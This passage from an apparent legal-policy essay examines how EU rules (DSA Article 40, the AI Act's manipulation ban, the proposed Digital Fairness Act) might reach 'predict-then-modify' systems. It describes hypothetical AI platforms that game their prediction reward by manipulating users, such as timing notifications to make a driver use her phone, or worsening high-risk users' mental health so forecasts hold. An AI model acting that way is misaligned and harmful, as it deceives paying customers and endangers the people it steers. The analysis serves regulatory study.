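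Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, and this could include treatment logs. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Misleading an insurer about a model is a private dispute, so researchers would have to base their request on a wider risk, such as danger on the roads. The article also gives them no right to exempt a random half of users from any treatment. The European Commission has stronger powers, since it can order a very large platform to provide access to its algorithms and explain them, which could include the reward code.

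These rules probably would not apply at all to the ride-sharing version of the driver case. The DSA covers online intermediaries, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber's service in Spain was a transport service. The rules would apply to a large social network that sold the same scores.

The EU's AI Act targets manipulation more directly. It was still a proposal when Greene and colleagues wrote, and they couldn't tell which of its risk levels would cover behaviour modification. They thought software that adapts to each user might face stricter rules than interface tricks chosen by fixed A/B tests. Since February 2025, the final Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make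 an informed decision. It must lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Ana's case might qualify. A crash is significant harm, and the Act counts harm to other people too. But it would be hard to show that well-timed notifications are a manipulative technique and that they impaired her decision, when she would say that she just picked up her phone. Shmueli and Tafti's most extreme example would be easier to bring under the ban. The maker of a stress-reduction app wants to help people at high risk of mental health problems, but the platform that predicts their risk keeps its prediction error low by making them worse. Eva suffers no significant harm when the system nudges her to use an app less, so the ban wouldn't protect her or the customer who bought the forecast.

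Regulators have so far targeted engagement. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, because features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

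In November, the European Commission also issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* adds that the Commission considers TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective and wants the company to redesign the feed. TikTok says the Commission has misdescribed how its platform works. It can contest the preliminary findings before any decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

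According to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, the Commission proposed that TikTok test its algorithm regularly and stop using watch time to recommend videos. Dropping watch time goes further than adding a break reminder, because it changes what the recommender responds to. The change wouldn't affect a system whose reward is the gap between app use and a forecast, because such a system doesn't need watch time. The Commission's findings also fall well short of evidence for predict-then-modify. A feed that shows sad videos to sad people may make them sadder, but the Commission hasn't said that TikTok forecast their sadness for a customer and then tried to make the forecast come true.

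Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the case, which echoes two Amnesty International studies of children's feeds, but argues that real change needs binding design rules. The Commission proposed some such rules in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the Act, as well as a rewritten version of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but question its scope and coherence.

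The part of the proposal most useful to Ana would let people disable features that encourage excessive use, and persistent notifications are among the Commission's concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. Without notifications, the platform in the driver example would lose its main means of steering her. But she would have to find the setting first, and several members of the European Parliament objected to that in the press. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt complains that the proposal puts all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until people ask for them.

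The proposal would also restrict personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, particularly to influence what they buy. That might cover a system that learned to reach Ana when she was tired, if a court accepted that using an app while driving was the kind of choice the law protects. The insurer would get nothing from it, because the Act is about how businesses treat consumers. A company that bought misleading scores would have to rely on its contract, and would be wise to include the random exemption in it before the showcase week begins.
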